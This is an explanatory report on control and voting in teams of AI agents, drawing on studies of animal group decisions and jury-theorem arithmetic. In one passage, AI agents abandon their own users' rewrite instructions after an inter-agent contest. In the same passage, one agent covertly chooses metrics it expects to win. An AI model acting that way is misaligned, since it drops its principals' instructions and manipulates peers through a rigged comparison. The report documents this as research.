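# Hierarchical and Distributed Control in Teams of AI Agents: Accuracy, Error Propagation and Capture, with Evidence from Animal Groups

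## Shared decisions, leader-driven decisions and AI orchestrators

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as producing text. It might search the web, run code or edit files, then use the result to pick its next step. Developers now often run several agents as a team. One agent may plan the work, assign the parts and check the results (hierarchical control), or the agents may make decisions together (distributed control). Biologists have long studied a similar difference in animal groups, where one member may lead or many may contribute to decisions.

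One well-documented team of AI agents answers research questions for users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the user's request, works out a strategy and launches several specialized agents that search in parallel. Anthropic calls this an orchestrator-worker pattern in *How we built our multi agent research system*. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, while each worker carries out one part. Suppose a user asks how four countries tax company cars. The orchestrator can give each country to one worker, and at first the workers don't need to agree with each other. But if two workers return different rates for the same country, only one rate can go in the answer. The orchestrator could pick one itself, ask three more workers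 and count the answers, or have the two workers debate.

A flock of vulturine guineafowl, a ground-dwelling bird of East Africa, meets this problem every time it moves. Some birds set off one way and some another, and the rest must follow somebody or the flock splits. *Compromise or choose* takes up the classic model of such movements for this species. The model predicts that followers will head between the two directions when the angle between them is small, and take the majority's direction when it is large. The research team can likewise average two estimates of a tax rate, though that may not be wise. When the proposed answers are two different countries, it has to choose one.

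It is hard to tell how common agent teams are, because most figures count agents rather than teams. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool for coding and other office work, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. In many of these cases the user is presumably the orchestrator. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by June 2026, a user at the 99th percentile within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over parallel agents. In a broader business survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year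 earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

Teams also typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent does for an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. The extra tokens go to giving several agents the same background, to messages between them and to summaries at each handover. Anthropic has since published *Building agents*, which includes advice on when to merge such agents back into one.

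### Kinds of decision

*Consensus decision making in animals* (Conradt and Roper, 2005) is the source of much of the biologists' vocabulary. It defines a consensus decision as one in which the members of a group choose between mutually exclusive actions with the aim of all doing the same thing. Every member complies with the decision, but some may not have contributed to it or may dislike the result. In a combined decision, each animal chooses for itself and the group's behaviour is the sum of those choices, as when ants take up foraging or nest cleaning according to what needs doing nearby. The company-car team makes combined decisions while its workers search, and faces a consensus decision once their findings conflict.

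In a shared decision, many or all members contribute to the outcome. They may do this by averaging or through a quorum, the number of members that must support an option before the group commits to it. In a leader-driven decision, which biologists also call unshared or despotic, one or a few members decide for everybody. Conradt and Roper describe a continuum between these extremes. Graded leadership is the part of this continuum where every member has some influence but some have more. It is named separately here because it matters for AI teams.

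*Consensus Decisions* (Conradt, Roper and List, 2010) treats any method of deciding as an aggregation rule, a function that takes the members' individual choices and returns one choice for the group. If each member's vote between two options is *x*ᵢ = +1 or −1, a simple majority returns the sign of the sum of all the *x*ᵢ. A dictatorial rule returns the vote of one fixed member. Graded leadership, which falls between the two, can be represented by giving each vote a weight *w*ᵢ and taking the sign of the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

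Voting weights can be misleading about who controls a decision. In a team of five where the leader has three votes and the others have one each, the others can overrule the leader only if all four vote against it. If the leader has five votes, it always wins, because the others have only four between them. The decision is then leader-driven, even though all five members vote. Anyone assessing a team of agents in which "everyone has input" should therefore check whether any pattern of votes could defeat the lead agent.

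An animal that goes along with its group may incur what Conradt and Roper call a consensus cost, the loss in survival and reproduction from forgoing its own best action. Suppose five deer would ideally leave their resting place after 0, 10, 20, 30 and 90 minutes, and each minute too early or too late counts as one unit of cost for each deer. If the herd waits for the last deer, the total cost is 300. If it leaves as soon as three of the five are ready, at 20 minutes, the total is 110. Following a leader picked at random would give an average total of 160, but if that leader happened to be the middle deer, the total would be 110, the same as with the vote. Conradt and Roper argue that, as in this example, shared decisions have lower consensus costs mainly because they tend to be less extreme, and that having a say does little in itself. Where leaving too early does more harm than leaving too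 late, or the reverse, a quorum above or below a simple majority can reduce the total further.

The idea of a consensus cost applies only partly to AI. An orchestrator's workers normally serve the same user, so overruling one of them harms nobody unless it was right. This changes when agents act for different people. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers handed the software to the agent that had used Rust. The consensus cost fell on the (imaginary) users whose instructions the losing agents dropped.

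### Who talks to whom

A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, and its names for the four are useful because they describe little beyond topology.

| Team | Who talks to whom | Links with four workers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | each worker → a collector that merges the outputs; workers never talk | 4, one-way |
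| Centralized | orchestrator ↔ each worker; workers never talk to one another | 4 |
| Decentralized | every agent ↔ every other agent; no orchestrator | 6 |
| Hybrid | orchestrator ↔ each worker, plus some worker ↔ worker | more than 4 |

An orchestrator is appealing partly because it reduces the number of links a team needs. A centralized team with *n* workers needs *n* links, while a decentralized team of *n* agents needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. When *n* is 45, the centralized team needs 45 links and the decentralized team needs 990. Large decentralized teams often avoid needing so many links by using a shared noticeboard that every agent can read and write to.

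Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) instead has five patterns, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses an orchestrator with specialized delegates, a collaborative swarm and a distributed task force. The four-way scheme is more useful here because Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and varied how the agents were connected. The differences in performance, which depended heavily on the task, are therefore evidence about the arrangement itself.

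In animal groups, the pattern of social ties can determine who decides. Sueur, Deneubourg and Petit (2012), in *From Social Network (Centralized vs. Decentralized) to Collective Decision-Making*, simulated ten animals that had to move from one resting place to another. Each animal had a fixed amount of social attachment to divide among the other nine, and its chance of joining a departure rose with the strength of its ties to those already moving. In the "star" network, nine animals gave all their attachment to one central animal, while in the "equal" network each animal divided its attachment equally among the others. They ran 10,000 simulations of each network, with all the animals equally likely to set off first and none knowing more than the rest. The central animal still led in the star network because the others followed it more readily, but it lost that leadership as the ties became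 more even. Data from five groups of monkeys and lemurs fitted the same pattern.

A star network of monkeys and a centralized team of agents have similar wiring, but they can reach decisions differently. In Sueur and colleagues' model, animals copy those they are attached to, so their attachments determine who influences whom. In an AI team, the developer writes the rule for settling the answer separately from the wiring. Kim and colleagues list what the orchestrator's policy has to specify: how to combine the workers' outputs (by majority vote, say, or by a weighted synthesis), whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Two centralized teams with identical wiring can differ on all of these. In the independent team that Kim and colleagues tested, the collector strings the workers' outputs together without a vote or comparison,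 so the workers' judgements are never combined.

### Three things called control

Saying that an agent or an animal "controls" its group can mean that it holds the relevant information, that its judgement decides the outcome, or that it has the authority to assign tasks to the others, override them or stop them. The word rarely causes confusion in ordinary speech because one member often has all three.

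An orchestrator can assign all the work but settle the answer by majority vote. If it gives the disputed tax rate to five workers, and three return 20% and two return 25%, it reports 20%, whatever its own reading of the evidence. The workers have the information, because they have read the sources, and they share the decision. The orchestrator has all the authority, since it chose the workers, wrote their instructions and could have stopped any of them partway. A diagram of the team would show the orchestrator in charge, even though it has no vote on the tax rate. It still has some indirect influence because it words the question, and if it also decides when to stop asking, it can stop when the majority favours the answer it prefers.

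Anthropic has run a team with nearly the opposite arrangement. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and let them divide the work among themselves. The agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and real.

In a honeybee swarm, a small subgroup has the information and makes the decision, but no bee has authority over any other. About 5% of the bees, the scouts, inspect possible nest sites, and Conradt and Roper report that each scout's opinion counts equally. The other 95% contribute nothing to the decision and follow it. Even despotic animals tend to have little authority. A dominant male chacma baboon can choose where the troop feeds, against the foraging interests of most of its members, but Conradt and Roper doubt that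 a dominant animal can usually force a group to comply, especially a large one. The others follow because leaving the group would be worse for them.

An orchestrator has much more power over its workers than an animal leader has over its followers. It creates its workers, supplies what they know about the task and can switch them off, and a worker has no other group to join. Findings about animal leaders therefore apply best to orchestrators when they concern information and judgement, and poorly when they depend on followers being free to ignore the leader, which is a large part of what keeps animal leaders in check.

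Giving one agent formal authority may also have little effect. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game, one version of the instructions named an agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, but the games were bad under every version, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a benefit even if there was one.

Votes can go wrong for a related reason. Anthropic also had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that no other agent had, and these pointed to the right one. The agents talked and then voted as equals. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Most of the groups failed to use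 what their members knew, even though the decision was fully shared.

### Accuracy, robustness and who pays

Which arrangement is better depends on which of three criteria matters most. Accuracy is how often the group's decision is right. Robustness is how well the group keeps deciding correctly when a member fails, whether through a breakdown, a bad source or sabotage. The third criterion is how the members share the burdens of deciding together, and whether that is fair.

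A team that is more accurate when all its members work properly can do much worse when one fails, as a simple calculation shows. One team of five follows a leader that is right 95% of the time. Another takes a majority vote among five members, each right 75% of the time and making mistakes independently; by Conradt and Roper's figures, such a group is right about 90% of the time. If one member of the voting team fails and always gives the wrong answer, the team's accuracy drops to about 74%, whichever member it is. The leader's team stays at 95% if the same failure hits a follower but drops to zero if it hits the leader. If every member is equally likely to fail, the leader's team still averages 76%, slightly better than the voting team. The argument against relying on a leader therefore depends on the worst outcome, and it is stronger if the leader is more likely to fail than the other members,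 as it would be if an attacker could choose the target.

Authority complicates this, because an orchestrator that is working properly can detect and replace a faulty worker, which a flock cannot do. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group. In one failure they describe, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, which testing each agent alone would miss.

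Accuracy also presupposes that one answer is right for the whole group. This is true of honeybees choosing a nest site, because the best site is best for every bee and the scouts differ only in what they have seen. Conradt and colleagues treat such differences of information separately from differences of interest. In many hoofed animals, females with young prefer feeding grounds that are safer but have poorer food than those males prefer, and pooling information will not remove that disagreement. Most orchestrator teams today resemble the bees, since all the agents work for one user.

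Sharing a decision does not spread its costs evenly either. In the imaginary herd that left after 20 minutes, the deer that wanted to stay for 90 bore 70 of the 110 units of cost. Harel, Loftus and Crofoot (2021) found a similar imbalance when they tracked wild baboons for *Locomotor compromises maintain group cohesion in baboon troops on the move*. Every animal adjusted its pace to keep the troop together, but the smaller ones bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Knowing who decided is also not enough to tell who benefits. A badly informed leader can harm itself along with everyone else, as Conradt and Roper point out, and equal votes rarely benefit all members equally. This problem was sharper in the contest between Anthropic's programming agents. All three agreed to the test, but in one run the Rust agent had been looking for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others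 and that Rust would probably win.

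## Who decides in wild animal groups

To find out which baboon decides where a troop goes, biologists need to know where most of its members are at the same moment. In late 2012, researchers in Kenya fitted GPS collars to 25 olive baboons. According to UC Davis' *Baboons on the Move Practice Democracy*, nobody had tracked a large group of primates by GPS before. For two weeks, the collars recorded each animal's position once a second, to within a quarter of a metre, for a total of about 20 million records.

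Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues used these positions to work out whom the baboons followed (*Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons*, 2015). The baboons showed no preference for following dominant animals, even though baboon society is strongly ranked. A baboon was more likely to follow when several animals set off in the same direction.

### Pulls and anchors

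The method tracks the distance between two animals at a time. Suppose baboon A walks away from baboon B until they are 20 metres apart. If B then walks towards A, A has "pulled" B. If A comes back instead, B has "anchored" A. To filter out GPS errors and small movements, the researchers ignored cases where the gap changed by less than 5 metres or where both animals moved by almost the same amount. They then grouped all the attempts to pull the same animal that overlapped in time. If three baboons leave B at once, two heading north and one east, the researchers can see which directions B could have taken and which one it took.

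Strandburg-Peshkin told National Geographic that all of this came from one troop, and wanted to know whether other groups or species would show the same patterns. *Compromise or choose* partly answered this by repeating the analysis on two groups of vulturine guineafowl at the same research centre, with tags on almost all the adults. Its 502,253 cases of one bird setting off and another following or staying make the estimates precise for those two groups, but give little information about how much other groups might differ. Farine worked on both projects, and the second reused the first one's computer code, which makes the two species easy to compare but means that any flaw in the method would affect both results.

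The guineafowl analysis measures agreement among the initiators (the animals setting off) by averaging arrows of length 1 that point from the follower towards each initiator. Agreement is the length of the average arrow. For two initiators separated by an angle *θ*, as seen from the follower, it equals cos(*θ*/2): 1 if they are in the same direction, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are in opposite directions. Each extra initiator made a bird more likely to follow when agreement was high, but less likely to go anywhere when agreement was low.

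An orchestrator could respond to disagreement in the same way. If five workers return five different tax rates, voting is little help, and the orchestrator would do better to gather more evidence. Waiting also does less harm to a team of agents, which only uses more tokens, than to a flock that needs to feed.

### Averaging and choosing

When a baboon or a guineafowl does follow, it behaves as the classic model predicts, averaging the proposed directions when the angle between them is small and choosing one when the angle is large. The distribution of directions that followers took had one peak at small angles and two at large ones. In the baboons, the change came somewhere between 72 and 96 degrees. When followers chose between two clusters of initiators, they tended to follow the larger one.

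| | Olive baboons | Guineafowl, larger group | Guineafowl, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at which followers switch from averaging to choosing | 72–96° | 78–130° | about 117° |
| Lead in initiators at which followers choose the majority 80% of the time | 3 | 8–9 | 4–5 |
| Agreement that generally gives a better-than-even chance of following | above 0.3 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 |

The switch from averaging to choosing looks similar in the two species, but the baboons responded to much smaller majorities. The larger guineafowl group needed a lead of about a third of its members, and the smaller one about a quarter. *Compromise or choose* suggests that majorities may be harder to detect in larger groups, and that baboons may detect them better than guineafowl do. This limitation doesn't apply to AI, since a program can count votes exactly.

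For AI workers too, averaging makes sense only when the estimates are close. If one worker puts a company's yearly costs at $100 million and another at $1,000 million, one of them has probably misread a unit, and the average of $550 million would be wrong whichever worker made the mistake. The orchestrator then has to choose between the estimates, and it is less clear that it should follow the majority, as a guineafowl does. A bird that follows the majority benefits from staying with most of its flock, even if the majority has picked the wrong direction. An AI agent gets no such benefit from agreeing with a wrong majority. The birds' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that majorities are usually right.

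There is also some doubt about what the baboons were responding to. If two of them take the same road home and one starts a little earlier, the method can record a pull even though neither influenced the other. Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues (2017), in *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure*, acknowledged that the earlier analysis had left out the landscape. They used a drone to map the troop's habitat in three dimensions, then compared the places each baboon went with other places, about 5 metres away, where it could have gone. The best predictor of where a baboon went was how many others had been there in the previous four and a half minutes. The second best was the direction of the sleeping site, which the baboons left in the morning and headed back towards in the evening. They also tended to stay on a road once they were on it.

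Baboons still preferred recently used spots after the researchers controlled for whether any other baboon had ever used the place, so the preference reflects social influence and not just easy ground. That influence may work differently from a vote on where to go, because a baboon that steps where many others have just stepped will usually end up going with the majority without comparing any proposals.

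A baboon also does not need to keep track of the whole troop. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* found that the positions of four to six neighbours best predicted a baboon's movements, and that over periods longer than ten minutes its regular companions were the best predictor. *Individual-level movement bias leads to the formation of higher-order social structure* notes that, under the majority rule, such ties seem to have little influence when a movement begins. But the two explanations are hard to separate. An animal with many companions will often be in the larger faction, so followers who appear to be choosing the majority may be joining their companions.

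The tracking data also don't show why some baboons set off first. The University of Oxford's account of the research raises the possibility that some individuals can manipulate the process to gain more than their share of influence. An animal that often sets off first could do this even if every follower obeyed the majority rule, because it would have more influence over the directions the followers choose between.

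### A leader with food to gain

An experiment on another species, the chacma baboon of southern Africa, seems to contradict all this. *Dominance and affiliation mediate despotism in a social primate* (King, Douglas and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiment, and King's doctoral thesis, *Leadership, coordinated behaviour, and information use in a social primate* (2008), gives the full design. King worked with two wild groups in Namibia, one with 22 adults and the other with 14, each including four adult males. In each group's home range he laid out a patch of dried maize, about 80 grams per adult, in an area small enough for a few animals to keep the others out. The patch covered 315 square metres for the large group and 160 for the small one. After 20 days of trials with each group, he doubled the areas to make the food harder to monopolize and ran another 20 days with each.

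On 60 of the 80 days, the whole group went to the maize. They usually went straight there from their sleeping site and stayed for about 83 minutes, over 30% of normal daily foraging time. The dominant male was usually the first to arrive and generally ate the most. In the large group, he did less well when the patch was bigger, because he spent much of his time chasing others away.

King calculated each animal's consensus cost by comparing the bites it took in the maize patch with the bites it would normally take elsewhere in the same time. A few animals gained and most lost. He also calculated a skew index, which is zero when the differences between animals' shares are no greater than chance would produce. The index was between 0.005 and 0.009 for natural food and between 0.123 and 0.257 for the maize, roughly 25 to 40 times higher in each comparison. The individual losses are less certain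 than the skew. A bite of maize may be worth more or less than a bite of wild food, and the calculation counted only what an animal ate inside the patch, so it would overstate the loss of any baboon that found food around the edge.

The evidence that the male led is also weaker than it looks. King defined the leader as the first animal to enter the maize patch. But by then all the baboons could have known where the maize was, and the male had the best reason to hurry because he stood to eat most of it. King also treated visits to the maize as despotic decisions and visits to natural food as democratic ones, but did not test how the groups decided to visit natural food.

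Better evidence comes from the 20 days that did not follow the usual pattern. The small group stayed away from the maize on 12 days, and on nine of these the dominant male was mate-guarding, or staying close to a fertile female to keep rivals away. He never did this on days when the group visited. A mate-guarding male follows the female, and this female, who ranked in the middle of the group, lost food by visiting the patch. King describes only one such female, so the nine days are closer to a single observation than to nine independent ones. Still, it is hard to see why the whole group would have stayed away if the male's movements had made no difference.

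The large group stayed away from the maize on two days and split up on six. One morning in June 2006, four animals left the sleeping site for the maize, arrived at 6:21, ate for 70 minutes and rejoined the others at 8:15. About as many animals broke away as benefited from the maize, so on those days the majority did what suited it.

The others usually followed the male even though he didn't herd them, and they showed no sign of learning to refuse as the trials went on. Animals with stronger grooming ties to him followed more closely, but genetic relatedness made no difference. King suggests that the long-term benefits of these ties, such as protection for a female's infants, outweighed the lost food. In the small group, half of the adult females had social ties with the leader, compared with a third in the large group, which was the only one to split. With only two groups, it is impossible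 to tell whether the weaker ties or the group's size caused the splits.

These reasons for following don't apply to AI workers, which have no such ties and can't leave. The small group's missed visits are more relevant to AI teams, because they show how a leader's distraction can affect the whole group. Most of the followers benefited in that case, but an orchestrator preoccupied with one part of a task can hold up workers that are able to do the rest.

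### Why the baboon studies disagree

Evidence from chacma baboons without maize suggests that the species is not simply more despotic than olive baboons. *Group decision-making in chacma baboons* (Sueur, 2011) reports 61 departures in a South African group of 11, which had one adult male and five adult females. The male started 27 of the departures and the females started 32 between them, or about six each. Females drew as many followers as the male when they set off, and nearly nine in ten departures included the whole group. The male had more influence than any female because he set off more often, which makes this graded leadership. Because the group had only one adult male, it is impossible to tell whether he set off more often because of his sex, his rank or his larger appetite.

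Species with much the same social structure can share decisions very differently. Hamadryas baboons and Guinea baboons both live in small family units that join into larger bands. Hamadryas males herd their females and start almost every departure. Montanari, O'Hearn and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, found that both sexes started departures among Guinea baboons in Senegal. Males made 91 attempts and females 52, but 87% of the males' attempts and 81% of the females' succeeded, a difference small enough to be chance. Montanari and colleagues also warn that studies of baboons are hard to compare directly because their methods differ.

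Both studies could be right, because they measured different kinds of decisions. The olive baboon study pooled a huge number of small movements, many of them probably no more important than which side of a tree to pass, while King's experiment looked at one large decision a day. A troop could share thousands of small decisions and still follow one animal to food in the morning.

The maize also gave one animal an unusually strong reason to lead, since he could take most of it and knew where it would be each morning. This is probably the main reason for the different results, but an animal that can guard food doesn't always lead the group. *Compromise or choose* describes earlier observations in which dominant guineafowl drove others off a concentrated patch of food, and the excluded birds then became more likely to lead the group away. Chacma baboons that couldn't get at the maize mostly waited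 nearby. The difference may depend on how much the followers needed the animal guarding the food, or it may arise because one study covered arrivals at food and the other covered departures.

Collaring King's groups on days with and without maize would do much to settle the question. Until then, his experiment is good evidence that a leader with a strong incentive and close social ties can lead a group to a place where most of its members lose out, but poor evidence that baboons normally make decisions this way. The result also conflicts with Conradt and Roper's cost model, which favours shared decisions.

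### Rank and influence

Dominance and leadership are easy to confuse because the same animal often has both. Dominance is the ability to win contests, over food for example, while leadership is influence over what the group does. Guineafowl are useful for separating them because they have a steep and stable pecking order. To measure leadership, *Compromise or choose* calculated an influence index for every pair of birds:

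*I*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ⱼᵢ) / (*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ⱼᵢ)

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the number of times bird *i* pulled bird *j*. If *i* pulled *j* 30 times and *j* pulled *i* 10 times, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. The index is 1 if *i* did all the pulling and 0 if the birds pulled each other equally often.

Within each sex, a guineafowl's rank had no effect on its influence. Higher-ranking birds had more influence when males and females were considered together, but every male outranks every female, so that pattern reflected differences between the sexes. When one male and one female set off in different directions, the follower chose the male 54% of the time in one group and 55% in the other. Males also started more movements on average, although many females started more than some males did.

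Males may have this modest advantage because they stay in the group where they hatched, while females move away. Staying gives males longer relationships with the other birds and probably a better knowledge of the area. The researchers couldn't compare this with the olive baboons because the baboon study hadn't explicitly tested for a difference between the sexes. Their method also provides little information about when a group leaves, and females may have more influence over that.

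In homing pigeons, leadership is even more clearly separate from rank. *Compromise or choose* summarizes work by Nagy and colleagues, who found that pigeons in flight form a hierarchy that determines which birds lead and which follow. This hierarchy is unrelated to the dominance hierarchy, so a pigeon that pushes others away from food may follow those same birds in flight.

Developers of AI teams can measure influence much as the guineafowl researchers did, by counting in a team's logs how often each agent changes its answer to match another's. If a supposedly equal reviewer almost always gives way to the agent that wrote the code, its approval adds little. Developers should also check for shared sources, because an agent may switch to another's answer after both read the same web page, just as two baboons may take the same road without one following the other.

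### Whether the group was right

Most of these studies show who has influence, but not whether the group made the right decision. When the olive baboons went north with the majority, nobody knew what they would have found to the east. King came closer by measuring how much food each animal got, but that shows who gained from the decision, and most of the losers had different interests from the leader. Measuring accuracy requires a task where all members want the same thing and the right answer is known.

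Pigeons flying home meet both conditions, since a direct route is better than a roundabout one. Biro and colleagues found that pigeons released in pairs flew home more directly than pigeons released alone (*Compromise or choose*). When the two birds preferred similar routes, they took a route between the two. When their preferences were too far apart, either the pair split up or one bird became the leader.

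Averaging would explain at least part of the improvement. If one bird would head 20 degrees too far left and the other 10 degrees too far right, their average is 5 degrees off, which is better than either bird alone. If both would head too far left, by 20 and 10 degrees, the average is 15 degrees off, and the pair would do better to follow the more accurate bird. The benefit of averaging depends on the birds' errors being at least partly different. A companion might also help in other ways, such as by making a nervous bird less likely to stray, so the straighter routes may not be due to shared judgement alone.

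Researchers can study how a group combines its members' judgements by watching ants carry food home. In *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*, Carlesso, Stewardson and colleagues (2024) gave ants from nine laboratory colonies a dead grasshopper tied to the floor with a 10-centimetre string. Once the string was taut, the ants could still swing the grasshopper from side to side, and the researchers filmed it for ten minutes to measure how far it swung from its average direction. They used grasshoppers of three weights, up to 3.5 grams, because heavier ones attract more carriers.

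The test works because leadership and shared judgement produce opposite patterns. If a few informed ants steer while the rest keep pulling the way the load is already moving, the grasshopper swings back and forth regularly, and larger teams swing it further because they are harder to turn. If every ant has a rough idea of the way home and pulls accordingly, the movements are irregular and get smaller as the team grows, because individual errors cancel out. In 35 trials the weaver ants showed the second pattern, with swings that shrank in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of carriers, so a team four times as large swung about a quarter as far. The pattern held among teams with similar loads per ant, which suggests that heavier grasshoppers alone don't explain why larger teams were steadier.

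The experiment measured how far each team swung from its own average direction, not from the direction of the nest, so it supports a narrower claim than the greater navigational accuracy that Carlesso and colleagues describe. A team whose members all made the same mistake would have pulled just as steadily the wrong way. The result shows that pooling reduces random error, but not whether it reduces errors the ants have in common.

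Longhorn crazy ants followed a leader in earlier tests with the same set-up, probably because their carriers know less about the route than weaver ants do. A crazy ant loses its bearings soon after it takes hold of a load, so most of the carriers have nothing useful to contribute and the team depends on newcomers that have just seen the way. Weaver ants are excellent navigators and seem to keep some idea of the route while they carry. A team of AI agents can be in either position, depending on how its developer sets it up. Five workers that have each read the sources on a disputed tax rate resemble the weaver ants, and combining their answers may cancel out some mistakes. If the workers have seen only the orchestrator's summary, their five votes add very little, because everything they know about the rate came from the orchestrator.

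## When many independent judgements beat one informed leader

The case for asking five workers about the same tax rate rests on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct by some outside standard. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives its two premises. The first is that every member has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is more than one half. The second is that the members' errors are independent, so knowing that one member is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. If both premises hold, larger groups (of odd size, to avoid ties) are more often right, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow.

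Suppose nine agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least five of them are, which has the probability

*P* = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 5 to 9

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of nine. The five terms are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, which add up to about 90.1%. A lone leader has to be right more often than that to do better than the vote.

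A majority of seven such agents is right 87.4% of the time. Adding two more agents can change the result only when the first seven split four to three. The new agents correct a wrong majority if both are right, which happens in 4.8% of decisions, and overturn a right majority if both are wrong, which happens in 2.0%. The net gain of 2.7 points raises the team's accuracy to 90.1%. Corrections are more common than new errors whenever *p* is above one half, but close votes become rarer as the group grows, so each extra pair adds less.

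| Accuracy of each member | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |

When each agent is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding agents makes the majority less accurate. If the nine agents are each right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question has a tempting wrong answer, their majority is right about 27% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, even a huge group would not be infallible, since real voters share evidence and habits of thought and so make some of the same mistakes.

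The majority is right 90.1% of the time on average, but its accuracy depends heavily on the winning margin. If both options are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ, where *m* is the winning margin. When the nine agents split five to four, which they do about a quarter of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. It is right 93% of the time at six to three and 99% at seven to two. An orchestrator that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the workers', should therefore keep its own answer if the workers vote five to four against it, but switch to theirs if the vote is six to three.

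But dissent doesn't mean something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that larger panels are more reliable but also more likely to look divided. By their formula, at least two of the nine agents will be on each side about 80% of the time. Someone who trusted the team only when it was nearly unanimous would reject most of its correct answers.

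### Why the middle member's choice costs least

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is right for everybody. In 2003 Conradt and Roper published a model in which each member has a different best answer. A group of *n* animals begins an activity, such as grazing, together, and each animal has its own ideal time to stop. These times run from *t*₁, the earliest, to *t*ₙ, the latest. If the animals decide by majority, the group stops at the median ideal time. If a leader decides, the group stops at the leader's ideal time. Each animal's loss is proportional to the gap between the actual time and its own ideal.

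The animals' total deviation from their ideal stopping times is smallest when the group stops at the median. Suppose there are nine animals and the group is about to stop at the third one's ideal time. Continuing until the fourth one's time would increase the deviation for three animals and reduce it by the same amount for the other six, so the total would fall. It keeps falling until the fifth animal's time. After that, every extra minute hurts at least five animals and helps at most four. In general, if Δᵢ is the gap between *t*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁, it adds *i* × Δᵢ to the total if the group stops later and (*n* − *i*) × Δᵢ if it stops earlier. Stopping at the median adds the smaller amount for every gap.

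If the nine ideal times are ten minutes apart, members miss their ideal times by a total of 200 minutes when the group acts at the median time and 360 when it acts at either extreme. With a leader picked at random, the total averages 267 minutes, a third more than with the vote. The excess is exactly a third for any odd group size if the times are evenly spaced. As with the five deer, the vote does better because it always picks a middling time, while a random leader's ideal time may be near an extreme.

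The group stops when the leader wants to, so the followers bear all of the 267 minutes, or about 33 each, compared with 22 each under a vote. When any animal is equally likely to want to stop early or late on a given day, every follower is better off voting. When the same animals always want to stop early, an early leader suits them, but more than half the group still does better with a vote.

A simple majority is the best threshold only if stopping too early and stopping too late are equally bad. Suppose each minute of stopping too early does twice as much harm as each minute of stopping too late. When a fraction *F* of the group already wants to stop, continuing for one more minute adds *F* × 1 units of harm from stopping late and avoids (1 − *F*) × 2 units of harm from stopping early. Continuing is worthwhile until these are equal, at *F* = 2/3, so a group of nine should wait until six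 want to stop. In general, the threshold is the harm per minute of stopping too early divided by the sum of the per-minute harms of stopping too early and too late.

### How good an expert has to be

So far every animal has known its own ideal time, but the model also covers groups whose members misjudge it. Their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation *σ* for an ordinary member and a smaller *σ*ₗ for a better-informed leader. If the errors are small compared with the differences between members' ideal times, the leader's knowledge doesn't help, because the group's main problem is still to avoid an extreme choice. If the errors are large, the main question is whose estimate is closest to the truth.

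The typical size of an error drawn from a bell curve is about 0.8 times the spread, so following the leader costs each member about 0.8*σ*ₗ on average. The shared decision depends on the median of *n* estimates, whose errors partly cancel. If they are independent, the median has a spread of about 1.25*σ*/√*n*. The factor of 0.8 applies to both sides and drops out, and following the leader is better only if

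*σ*ₗ < 1.25*σ*/√*n*

A leader must be much better informed than the other members to beat the group's combined judgement. In a group of nine, the leader's spread must be below 0.42 of an ordinary member's, and in a group of twenty-five it must be below 0.25. If ordinary members misjudge the time with a spread of 60 minutes, the leader's spread must be under 25 minutes in the group of nine and under 15 minutes in the group of twenty-five.

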